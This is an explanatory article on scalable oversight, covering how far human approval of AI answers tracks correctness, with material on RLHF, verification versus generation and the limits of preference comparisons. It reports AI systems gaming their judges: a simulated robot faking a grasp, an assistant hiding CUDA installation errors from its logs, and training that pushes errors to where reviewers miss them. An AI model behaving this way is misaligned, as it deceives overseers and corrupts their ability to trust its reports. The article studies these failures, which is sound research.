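# Evaluating AI claims that people cannot verify unaided: where human approval stops being sufficient

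## What does human approval tell us about an AI's answer?

AI systems such as ChatGPT answer questions, write code and, increasingly, carry out research. Developers train these systems largely on human judgements of their outputs, and users rely on the same kind of judgement when they decide whether to act on an answer. An *approval* is a favourable judgement of this kind, whether a rating, a preference between two outputs or a sign-off. The *ground truth* is whether the output is correct, whatever anyone thinks of it. Approval is a good guide to ground truth when the person judging would have noticed a mistake, but it is less reliable when they would not have. *Scalable oversight* is the study of how to supervise AI systems in that second situation.

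Someone on the telemedicine site HealthTap asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, a condition in which air gets trapped under the skin. A doctor on the site answered no. The condition usually comes from a collapsed lung and is treated with a drainage tube between the ribs, while lung reduction is an elective procedure that has little to do with it. When the same question was given to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, its answer was that surgery might improve the condition but was not guaranteed to. A reader who had never heard of subcutaneous emphysema and saw only GPT-3's answer would find it relevant, grammatical and suitably cautious. They would accept it because they had nothing to compare it with.

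Most people in that position accept such answers. The exchange comes from *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), which NEJM AI published a year later as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. Four physicians graded GPT-3's answers to 150 HealthTap questions and rated 56% accurate. Then 96 lay people each read ten questions with a response from either a doctor or GPT-3, without knowing which. They called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid and 87% of the inaccurate ones, compared with 81% of the doctors' answers.

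GPT-3 is very old, and the participants only imagined themselves as patients, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for current systems. But the study was right to measure both how often people accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

### Approval in training and approval before use

The best-known method for training on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which dealt with simulated robots and Atari games. A learning system needs feedback on hundreds or thousands of hours of its own behaviour, and having a person watch all of it would take too much human time. The paper's solution was to collect a smaller number of human comparisons, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as the feedback.

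Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, and their account shows the steps well. About 40 contractors, known as labelers, first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The labelers then took sets of between four and nine outputs for the same prompt and ranked each set from best to worst. (A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so this is a cheap way to get a lot of them.) On these comparisons the team trained a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number r, a prediction of how favourably people would judge that output. Only the difference between two scores has a meaning:

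P(a labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that the labeler picks A, and a lead of three points to a 95% chance. In the last step, optimisation, the language model answered prompts from a further set of about 31,000, with no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher-scoring answers. A penalty for drifting too far from the earlier, imitation-trained model limited how much the algorithm could exploit quirks in the reward model.

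Correctness affects this arithmetic only to the extent that labelers notice errors and rank outputs lower for them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their labelers and themselves. When the criteria conflicted, they prioritized helpfulness during training and asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

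Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one of a family of preference fine-tuning methods. Some of these train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. This makes the process simpler, but the information still comes from people saying which output they prefer.

People also give approval after training, when they decide whether to use a particular output. A clinician may read a draft answer before a patient sees it, or an engineer may approve a piece of code. Under OpenAI's service terms, as quoted in Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, clinicians must always verify what ChatGPT for Healthcare provides and exercise independent professional judgement. Members of the public mostly have to judge answers themselves. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* describes a 60-year-old who consulted ChatGPT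 and then changed his diet without a clinician checking the advice. He consumed sodium bromide that he had bought online, and three months later he arrived in an emergency department with bromide poisoning, paranoia and hallucinations.

When a person signs off on an existing answer, their approval should make it more likely that the answer is correct. In RLHF, approval is also what the model is trained to increase. The model can gain approval by being right more often or by being wrong in ways that labelers don't catch, and the reward model scores both the same. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that training for approval concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to spot. Human approval of a model's answers therefore means something different once the model has been trained to get that approval.

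What approval tells us also depends on what the judge has to work with. *Unaided verification* means establishing that a claim is correct with one's own knowledge, time and ordinary tools (a textbook, a calculator), without help from another AI system. Time is part of the definition because it can determine whether a person is able to check a claim. In one task from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), participants had five minutes to answer questions about a short story of about 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. College-educated adults can normally answer such questions. With enough time, any of the participants could have checked a claim about the plot, but they could not verify it unaided in five minutes.

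### How much is one approval worth?

Three numbers settle it. Let b be the share of an AI system's answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that the judge approves, and f the *false approval rate*, the share of wrong answers that the judge approves. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an approved answer is correct:

P(correct | approved) = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

A fairly good judge might approve 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones (t = 0.9, f = 0.2). If this judge sees 1,000 answers from a system that is right half the time on the task (b = 0.5), the judge will approve 450 of the 500 correct answers and 100 of the 500 wrong ones. So 450 of the 550 approved answers, or 82%, are correct.

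If the same judge moves to a harder task, where the system is right one time in ten (b = 0.1), the judge approves 90 of the 100 correct answers and 180 of the 900 wrong ones. Only 90 of the 270 approved answers, or 33%, are correct. This share falls because there are many more wrong answers to approve by mistake, even though the judge is as careful and skilled as before. For 82% of approved answers to be correct again, with t still at 0.9, the judge would have to cut the false approval rate from 20% to about 2%.

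In practice, the judge will probably also be less accurate on the harder task, since whatever makes a question difficult for the system often makes the answer difficult to check. Holding t and f fixed is therefore optimistic.

The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. An approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f. For the judge above that factor is 4.5, which makes the approval useful. If t = f, the factor is 1, the formula reduces to b, and the approval carries no information. This is true of a judge who approves everything (t = f = 1) and of one who tosses a coin (t = f = 0.5). It is also true of a conscientious judge who reads closely and rejects a tenth of the answers, but rejects right and wrong ones at the same rate, even though this judge looks like a working safeguard from the outside.

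Approval by the lay readers in the medical study was weak evidence that an answer was accurate. They approved 95% of accurate answers (t = 0.95) and 87% of inaccurate ones (f = 0.87), which implies they would approve about 91% of GPT-3's answers overall. Approval by one of these readers therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is accurate by about 1.09. Since 56% of GPT-3's answers were accurate to begin with, an approved answer has roughly a 58% chance of being accurate.

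The readers may have been somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones than 95 against 87 suggests, because some of the answers labelled "inaccurate" may have been fine. The physicians who supplied the ground truth knew which responses came from an AI. Shekar and colleagues compared the grades of physicians who knew the source with those of a second group who did not. The informed physicians rated the AI responses well below the doctors' responses for accuracy, while the blind group found no significant difference. Mislabelling in either direction brings the measured t and f closer together.

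That complication reflects the main difficulty with the formula, which is obtaining its inputs. An approval rate is easy to collect, but a rate of 91% could come from an excellent system with a sharp judge or a mediocre system with a judge who can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Distinguishing these cases requires t and f, which can only be measured with help from someone who knows which answers were right. Shekar and colleagues could call in physicians to do this. When no available person can verify a claim, the false approval rate still exists, but nobody can measure it.

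### Where the problem was first stated

Researchers foresaw this problem well before chatbots were common, though the earliest version was milder than the current one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) introduced scalable oversight with the example of a robot that cleans an office. The robot's true reward is roughly how happy its owner would be with the result after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so training has to rely on quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy when they walk in or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot that hides the mess under the rug does well on both. In this version, people could judge the work reliably if they had enough time. The paper therefore proposes letting the robot see its true reward on only a small fraction of occasions and having it learn which quicker signals predict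 that reward.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers tasks such as setting economic policy, advancing the scientific frontier and managing the security of a large computer network. One person can neither do such a task nor understand enough of the information involved to judge how well someone else does it, however much time they have. Outcomes, such as economic growth over several years, might eventually show how well the task was done, but this feedback is very slow to learn from. People therefore use proxies. The paper gives the example of user-reported satisfaction, which might track long-term benefit quite well until a system starts to maximise it. The system may then keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

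Bowman and colleagues emphasize the gap between supervisor and system, and most people now use their definition: supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills that the task requires. They allow for models that know important things their supervisors don't, and for models that deliberately try to mislead them. Their example, taken from Ajeya Cotra, is close to the HealthTap case. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, along with much outdated and debunked material. They ask whether a group of non-clinicians could get it to give only appropriate advice without ever asking a clinician or opening the medical literature. The group would have no straightforward way to be certain that any of its decisions was right.

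*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which quotes the 2016 and 2022 definitions, reports progress on such oversight protocols in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier AI lab using them in production.

### Where approval works

Approval still works well for a large share of what people ask AI systems to do. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though it is hard to write a precise rule for what counts as one. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to argue that a task can lack clear evaluation criteria and still be easy to supervise. In their account, approval fails when the criteria are unclear and human judgement is also systematically flawed.

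RLHF has reduced errors that labelers can see. Ouyang and colleagues looked at tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where the output should contain only information from the input. GPT-3 made things up in 41% of cases, and InstructGPT, the version trained with RLHF, did so in 21%. A labeler can check a summary against its source to find invented details, so f is low for this kind of error.

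Other requests have no correct answer independent of what people approve of. An example prompt in the same paper asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal. If the person who asked for the story likes it, it's hard to see what further fact could show that they were mistaken. Requests to generate text or brainstorm ideas made up about 57% of the prompts in the InstructGPT data. Even for these requests, it matters whose approval is measured. The labelers were not the customers who had written the prompts, and they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. That disagreement is harmless when they are judging a bear story, but when two labelers disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong, and the reward model is trained on both judgments.

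Many answers mix the two kinds of content, and a single approval covers both. A reply to a medical question, for example, has a tone, a level of clarity and medical claims. The lay readers in the HealthTap study rated how well they understood each response on a five-point scale. Doctors' responses averaged 3.97, accurate AI answers 4.58, and inaccurate AI answers 4.48.

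## When can people check an answer they could not have produced?

Someone who can't solve a hard Sudoku can still easily check whether another person has solved it. But the lay readers in the HealthTap study could neither have written the medical answers nor checked them. Many plans for supervising AI systems that outperform people depend on people being able to check answers they could not have produced, so it matters how many tasks allow this.

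A judge may have any of four abilities. *Generating* is producing a correct answer oneself, and *verifying* is establishing whether a given answer is correct. *Ranking* is telling which of two answers is better. *Forecasting* is predicting what will happen if someone acts on an answer. A judge can have one of these abilities without another, as the table shows with rough entries for a judge with relevant training, a few days to spend and no help from another AI system.

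| Task | Generate | Verify | Rank two answers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorise a 2,000-digit product of two primes | No | Yes, with one multiplication | Yes, by checking both | Partly: the factors break any encryption built on that number, but the damage depends on who has them |
| Prove a hard theorem at length | Rarely | Sometimes, after days of work | Often for clarity, less often for correctness | Roughly: other proofs may come to rely on it |
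| Review a program's security | Yes, though the review may miss flaws | Yes for a reported flaw, no for "there are no flaws" | Yes, if only one review reports a real flaw | No: it depends on whether attackers find what the review missed |
| Recommend an economic policy | Possibly, without knowing it | No, not before the results are in | On some points, such as cost | Poorly |

Anyone with a computer can check a proposed factorisation of a 2,000-digit number, even when nobody could have found the factors. By contrast, an official can write a sensible policy recommendation in an afternoon and never find out whether it was right.

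### Why checking can take less work

Finding an answer often means searching through a huge number of candidates, while checking it means testing only one. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed pair by long multiplication takes about a million single-digit products, which a computer can do in a split second. Trying possible factors one at a time could require testing 10^1000 numbers. Better methods exist, but none is close to practical at this size, and internet security depends on factoring being this hard.

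Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives the example of a site like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to code, though any layperson can quickly see whether it works. A layperson would notice if photos failed to load but not if the site stored passwords carelessly, so how easy the check is depends on which property is being checked.

Computer science has a precise version of the idea. Take a class of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given set of rules can all be satisfied at once. The class belongs to *NP* if every "yes" has a *certificate*, a piece of extra information that lets a judge confirm the answer with little work. More exactly, there must be a checking procedure V such that, for every question x in the class:

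the answer to x is yes ⇔ there is a certificate c, no longer than p(|x|), for which V(x, c) accepts

Here |x| is the length of the question and p is a fixed polynomial, such as n² or n³. V must also finish within a polynomial number of steps, so neither the certificate's length nor the checking time grows exponentially as questions get longer. Because the arrow runs in both directions, V rejects every possible certificate when the true answer is "no". A judge who can run V therefore has a false approval rate of zero, even when the answer comes from a system that is trying to deceive them.

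The definition does not limit how hard the certificate is to find. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly. This conjecture is written P ≠ NP, where P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time.

*Satisfiability*, or SAT, is the standard example of a problem in NP. Suppose a host is deciding whether to invite Ann, Ben and Cal to dinner, and write A, B and C for "Ann comes", "Ben comes" and "Cal comes". The host has four conditions:

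1. Ann or Ben must come: A or B.
2. If Ann comes, Cal must come: (not A) or C.
3. If Ben comes, Cal must come: (not B) or C.
4. Ann and Cal can't both come: (not A) or (not C).

There are 2³ = 8 possible guest lists. Suppose an AI system says that one of them works and gives, as a certificate, the list with Ben and Cal but not Ann. Ben's presence meets the first condition, Cal's meets the third, and the other two hold because Ann is absent, so the host can confirm the answer without searching for it. With 300 people there would be about 2 × 10^90 possible lists, but the host would still only need to check a proposed list against each condition.

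Researchers on scalable oversight took up this example early. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues used it to show how a person could confirm an answer that only an AI could find.

### Claims that there is no solution, or no flaw

If we add a fifth condition, that Ben and Cal can't both come, no guest list works. This is harder to show than the earlier "yes", because finding one list that fails doesn't rule out the other seven.

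With three guests, a short argument can be enough to show that a set of conditions can't be met. Suppose Ann or Ben must come, each of them requires Cal, and neither may come with Cal. Whichever of them comes, Cal would have to be both present and absent. But nobody has found a way to guarantee a short argument for every set of conditions that can't be met, and most specialists believe it is impossible. (This is the belief that NP differs from co-NP, the class of questions whose "no" answers always have short certificates.) An AI system might correctly report that 300 people can't be seated under some set of rules, yet be unable to give the host a proof the host could check.

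The claim that a program has no flaw is of the same kind, because it covers every possible input. A single input that makes the program misbehave is a certificate of a flaw. Testing is a poor substitute for a certificate that the program has no flaw, because there can be too many inputs to try. A function that takes two 64-bit whole numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take around 10^22 years.

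Programmers can sometimes prove that software meets a specification and have a computer check the proof. Someone first has to write the specification, which states exactly what the software should do, and writing it can take as much work as writing the software. If the specification contains a mistake, the proof shows only that the software meets the mistaken specification.

Mathematical proofs are certificates too, but they can be long, and human readers make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes verifying ordinary written proofs as extremely labour-intensive.

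It also gives an example of how much a short proof can leave to the reader. An OpenAI model resolved the unit distance conjecture, a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in an 18-page proof. When people translated the result into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, it came to 1.2 million lines. The Lean version was this long mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem from first principles, while the written proof could cite it. So the 18 pages were enough to check the result only for a reader who already trusted that theorem.

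### Is verification easier in general?

In 2018, the alignment researcher Jan Leike and his colleagues described an approach to supervising AI that assumes evaluation is usually easier than generation. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he applies this principle to a language model that writes an entire code base. The code would probably contain many subtle bugs, and people are not very good at finding bugs. But if a second model points out a possible bug, people can check whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it.

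This works because the second model supplies the certificate. The second model is less help in checking a claim that there are no flaws. A reviewer can fix every bug it reports and ask again until it reports no more, but there may still be bugs that it can't find or hasn't reported.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on amplifying weak experts, argues more broadly in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that in research and development verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Supporting examples are easy to find. Most physicists could not have come up with general relativity, but they can see how well it fits the observations. Someone who doesn't know how to build a quantum computer can still run calculations on one and look at the results.

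John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that verification is not easier in general. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. This is easy, since a program that prints "hello" will do, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts. Wentworth thinks people get the opposite impression from problems in NP, a class defined to include only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

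Factorisation can illustrate Wentworth's point as well as Christiano's. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but someone who receives only the product will find it hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The natural reply to Wentworth is that a judge should insist on seeing the primes too, since whoever multiplied them could provide them. Similarly, if it isn't obvious that a program halts, the judge can ask for a simpler one.

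That reply works well where simpler answers exist, and it is sound practice for software. But the judge also rejects correct answers that come without a usable certificate. In the approval formula, the judge gets a low false approval rate (f) by accepting a low approval rate for correct answers (t). The reply doesn't work for the policy recommendation, because sending it back will never produce a recommendation that is obviously right.

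In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later guessed that he and Christiano differ because Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally *easy* in some sense, which is a stronger claim than that it is easier than generating them. The value of an approval depends on this stronger claim. If a proof takes ten years to find and one year to check, checking is ten times easier, but a referee with only a week still can't do it.

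Wei thinks checking an answer is much easier than producing it for some tasks, about equally hard for others, and harder for a third group. Confirming the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

What Wei adds is a claim about which tasks AI systems will master, which he calls *verifier's law*: the ease of training an AI to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that help:

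- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many solutions can be checked at the same time
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution
- solutions can be graded by degree and not only passed or failed

His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes and tests many candidate solutions. One of the problems it worked on, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons, has all five properties.

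The evidence for the law is suggestive at best. Wei notes that AI systems have solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all the popular ones have the first four properties. But he adds that a benchmark without those properties would be unlikely to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks on which to test the other half of the claim. Factorisation is also a difficult case for the law, because it has the first four properties and yet no AI system can factorise Cook's number. This doesn't refute the law, which covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", but it is hard to know in advance which tasks those are.

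If Wei is broadly right, AI systems would improve fastest on tasks where people or programs can check the answers. On tasks that are hard to check, the systems would be right less often (a lower b) and judges would let more errors through (a higher f). Both would reduce the chance that an approved answer is correct.

### Can people check the outputs that matter most?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that nobody could tell by inspecting a very powerful system's output whether its consequences would be good. He reasons that the system would consider options people don't think of, so they couldn't go through the possibilities themselves, and that its outputs would take effect through the real world, which people only partly understand. He is mainly thinking of "pivotal acts", actions drastic enough to prevent anyone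 else from building a catastrophically dangerous AI. If people could fully understand the effects of a system's plan in advance, he argues, the system would have to be much weaker than humans in that domain.

He compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design uses physical laws they don't know.

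The comparison supports his point about forecasting, but it is less convincing about verification, because the same person could adequately test the air conditioner by switching it on and feeling the cold air. Trying out a plan is not a suitable test if failure would be irreversible, because it means taking the risk that the test was supposed to rule out.

Christiano calls Yudkowsky's claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", mainly because he thinks checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every domain. He also rejects the idea that safety depends on a pivotal act. He thinks AI systems could reduce the danger by contributing to alignment research and by demonstrating convincingly how risky unaligned AI is, and no single contribution would have to be decisive. People would then have to check many smaller pieces of work instead of one enormous plan.

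This reply is strong against the claim that checking requires understanding all the effects. A programmer can confirm a reported bug without foreseeing everything that will follow from fixing it. But Christiano's evidence comes from research and development, where people can usually build something and see whether it works. In the same essay, he agrees with Yudkowsky that developers will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment. He says people will therefore have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning, instead of feedback from experiments, for some of the highest-level questions. His argument from experience is weakest for those questions, which include the ones that worry Yudkowsky.

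Of the four examples in the table, Christiano is clearly right about factorisation, and also right about the long proof if the judge has enough time. A security review supports his view if it reports a flaw, but supports Wentworth's if it reports none. The policy recommendation is closest to what Yudkowsky describes, though most policies give their authors a chance to notice and reverse a mistake.

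### When the system knows more facts

All of this assumes that an AI system's advantage is computational, in that it can carry out a search that a person can't. Lechner and colleagues object that the theory of scalable oversight assumes this too, and argue that an AI's advantage is more likely to lie in facts about the world that it has learned and people haven't. They draw on the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that an ordinary model of computation (or a quantum one) can efficiently simulate any computer that could physically exist. If that is true, even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP. When a system appears to do so, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein structures, they think it has probably learned something about the particular cases that occur in nature.

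A system that finds a guest list meeting every requirement can show the list as a certificate, which people can check against the requirements. But a system that has learned from millions of patient records that a drug is dangerous for people with a certain condition may have no comparably short certificate. Its evidence is spread across the records, so a doctor who wanted to confirm the claim might need to analyse them or run a trial.

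Some facts are hard to find but easy to check. Answering a question in the BrowseComp benchmark can require searching hundreds of websites, but once someone proposes an answer, a direct search will often show whether it fits. Such a fact is easy to check if someone has already written it down in a source the checker trusts. The facts that would make an AI system most useful to science are ones nobody has written down yet, so people can't confirm them by looking them up.

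### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and faulty answer keys

People do not always know what counts as a solution. Bowkis and colleagues, following a distinction drawn by Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A *crisp task*, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answers. A *fuzzy task* lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, for instance over what a research paper implies. When human judgement of a fuzzy task is also systematically flawed, Bowkis and colleagues call it a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*.

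The clarity of a criterion is separate from the work needed to apply it. Everyone can agree on what it would mean for 300 guests to have no possible seating plan, yet have no practical way to confirm it. People can quickly check whether a photograph shows a bus, even though the criterion they use is hard to define. Policy recommendations have neither a clear criterion nor a quick check.

Agreement among experts doesn't prove that an answer is correct. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves, without good evidence that it existed. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Later experiments tend to expose such mistakes in physics, but they do so less reliably in fields where hypotheses are hard to test, such as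 psychology.

Wei suggests that people can make some tasks easier to verify by doing part of the work in advance. Checking a competition maths answer is trivial with an answer key, and checking code takes moments with a thorough set of tests. Much of the training and evaluation of AI systems relies on this kind of preparation. But the judge then relies on whoever wrote the key or tests, and writing them involves decisions that are easy to get wrong. A programmer who writes tests, for example, has to decide which behaviours a correct solution must show. Bowkis and colleagues say that research tasks that look crisp also contain many judgement calls about details.

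Even answer keys written by experts have contained many errors. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark for testing AI systems on very difficult mathematics problems written by mathematicians. Epoch AI published a corrected version in June 2026, and according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. These problems had clear right answers, and the mathematicians who wrote them were about as well qualified as anyone to get them right.

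SWE-bench Verified is a widely used programming test in which AI systems try to fix real software problems, and prepared tests check their solutions. Human developers screened its 500 problems before release. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that AI models often failed (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark was flawed.

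The errors that OpenAI found lower t because they make the tests reject correct work. Tests can also be too lenient and accept incorrect work, which raises f. Lenient tests would mostly be found among the problems that models appeared to solve, which the audit did not cover.

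## Can people rank two answers when they can check neither?

Labelers in RLHF mostly say which of several answers they like best, not whether an answer is correct, and choosing a favorite is easier to do consistently. One person may give an essay seven out of ten and a harsher marker may give it five, but they may still agree that it is better than the next essay. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* relied on comparisons for this reason. People found it much easier to compare short video clips consistently than to score them consistently, and contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips.

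People can rank answers consistently without ranking them accurately. Almost anyone can see which of two clips looks more like a backflip, but choosing the better of two contradictory answers to a medical question means deciding which is right, so comparing them is no easier than checking them. People can sometimes rank answers they can't fully check, but only if they notice a difference related to correctness, such as a contradiction within one of two long proofs.

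### What a comparison can't express

Reward models predict labelers' choices from the difference between two answers' scores, using a 1952 formula called the *Bradley–Terry model*. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other, but the highest-rated player in a club of beginners may still be a beginner.

Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the labelers' choices as closely as possible. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, scores of 2 and 1 predict a 73% preference for the higher-scoring answer, and so do scores of −5 and −6. No number of comparisons can show which pair is right. The 2017 paper simply shifted its scores to average zero, so neither zero nor any other score marks the boundary between right and wrong answers. Labelers also usually compare answers to the same question, so their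 choices don't settle how a score on one question relates to a score on another.

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia and the two answers are "Sydney" and "Melbourne". The capital is Canberra, but if most labelers pick Sydney, that answer gets the higher score and training pushes the language model towards it. A labeler who knows the capital can't record that both answers are wrong by choosing one of them. Calling it a tie doesn't help, because a tie between two wrong answers looks the same in the data as a tie between two right ones. In the 2017 experiments people could also say that they couldn't compare two clips, but the researchers left those cases out of the training data.

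Some choices don't reflect a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes labelers who have no view and pick only because the task requires it from those who form a weak preference on the spot, based on whatever stands out. One warning sign is a labeler changing their answer when a question is repeated. This check can expose random picking, but a labeler who always chooses the longer answer would pass it.

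### A judge who sees confidence but not correctness

Labelers who can tell whether an answer sounds confident, but not whether it is correct, might prefer a confident answer to a hedged one 73% of the time and choose at random when both sound equally confident. The Bradley–Terry scores that fit these choices are 1 for every confident answer and 0 for every hedged one, whether right or wrong. A reward model with these scores would predict the labelers' choices as well as any model could, so testing it on more of their choices would not reveal that it ignores correctness.

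Now suppose the labelers improve. When two answers sound equally confident, they pick the correct one 62% of the time, which is equivalent to half a point for correctness. The scores become:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 1.5 |
| Wrong and confident | 1 |
| Correct and hedged | 0.5 |
| Wrong and hedged | 0 |

These labelers spot errors better than chance, but the reward model still ranks a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one. This happens whenever confidence affects the labelers' choices more than correctness does.

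Training on these scores rewards the system for sounding confident in every answer. This could make confidence a less useful clue to which answer is right, since the clue depends on the system sounding confident mostly when it is right (a later section covers what this training does to wrong answers).

### When the judge can't see what happened

The labelers in that example could see the whole answer but lacked the skill to judge it. People can also misjudge an answer when they have the skill but are missing information. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people judging the videos knew what grasping is, but they couldn't judge depth from that camera angle. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white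 lines to the scene as depth cues. A similar fix wouldn't have helped the lay readers in the HealthTap study, who could already see every word of the answers.

Hidden information matters more as AI systems do longer tasks on computers, because a user may see only a short log of what the system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of this. A sequence of events s has a true value G(s) to the judge, who sees only an observation o(s), such as a log. The judge considers which events could have produced the log, and values it at the average of G over those possibilities, weighted by how likely each one seems:

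G_obs(s) = E[G(s′) | the judge sees o(s)]

The judge's choices then follow the Bradley–Terry model, with G_obs as the score. Even with unlimited comparisons, RLHF therefore selects the behaviour that looks best to the judge on average, which may not be the best behaviour.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The assistant can also run the CUDA installation with error messages switched off, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. With the penalty for hiding an error set at one point, the outcomes have these values:

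| Outcome | True value | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers and CUDA both work | 11 | Both successes |
| Drivers only, CUDA not attempted | 1 | Drivers only |
| CUDA fails, error reported | −4 | Drivers and an error |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | −5 | Drivers only |

Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. Attempting it with errors visible is worth 3.5 on average (half of 11 plus half of −4), while attempting it with errors hidden is worth 3, so the judge is better off if the assistant reports errors.

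But a judge who sees only the driver message can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. If both seem equally likely, the judge values the log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5. That is better than the −4 for a reported failure, so hiding errors appears to be worth 4.5 on average, and RLHF teaches the assistant to do it. RLHF would favour open reporting only if the judge were more than 83% sure that a log with no mention of CUDA meant a hidden failure.

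Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The judge overestimates the results of this behaviour by more, on average, than those of the best behaviour, and this behaviour also looks better to the judge. The definition doesn't require the assistant to intend to deceive anyone.

A more suspicious judge can cause the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and the judge is 90% sure that a log with only the driver message means a hidden failure. The assistant should install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1. But the judge values that log at −4.4, while an open attempt at CUDA is worth −2.5 on average. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the attempt shows that it isn't hiding anything. This is called *overjustification*. The judge underestimates the assistant by less, but the true value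 of the assistant's work falls. Similarly, a PhD student might spend an entire weekly meeting detailing last week's work and leave no time to discuss what to do next.

The main theorem covers cases where the same events always produce the same observation. If RLHF selects a behaviour that isn't truly optimal over one that is, the selected behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the optimal one. The judge in this theory weighs up the possibilities consistently, which Lang and colleagues consider an optimistic assumption about real people.

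Lang and colleagues tested a training method that accounts for what the judge can't see. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF failed, it found the best behaviour in three. In the fourth, the first case above, the assistant still learned to hide errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not error messages were switched off, so comparisons can't determine how much the judge values each kind of success. The method also needs an accurate description of what the judge believes, which was available for the simulated judges but would be hard to get for a real person.

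### What raters go by when they don't check

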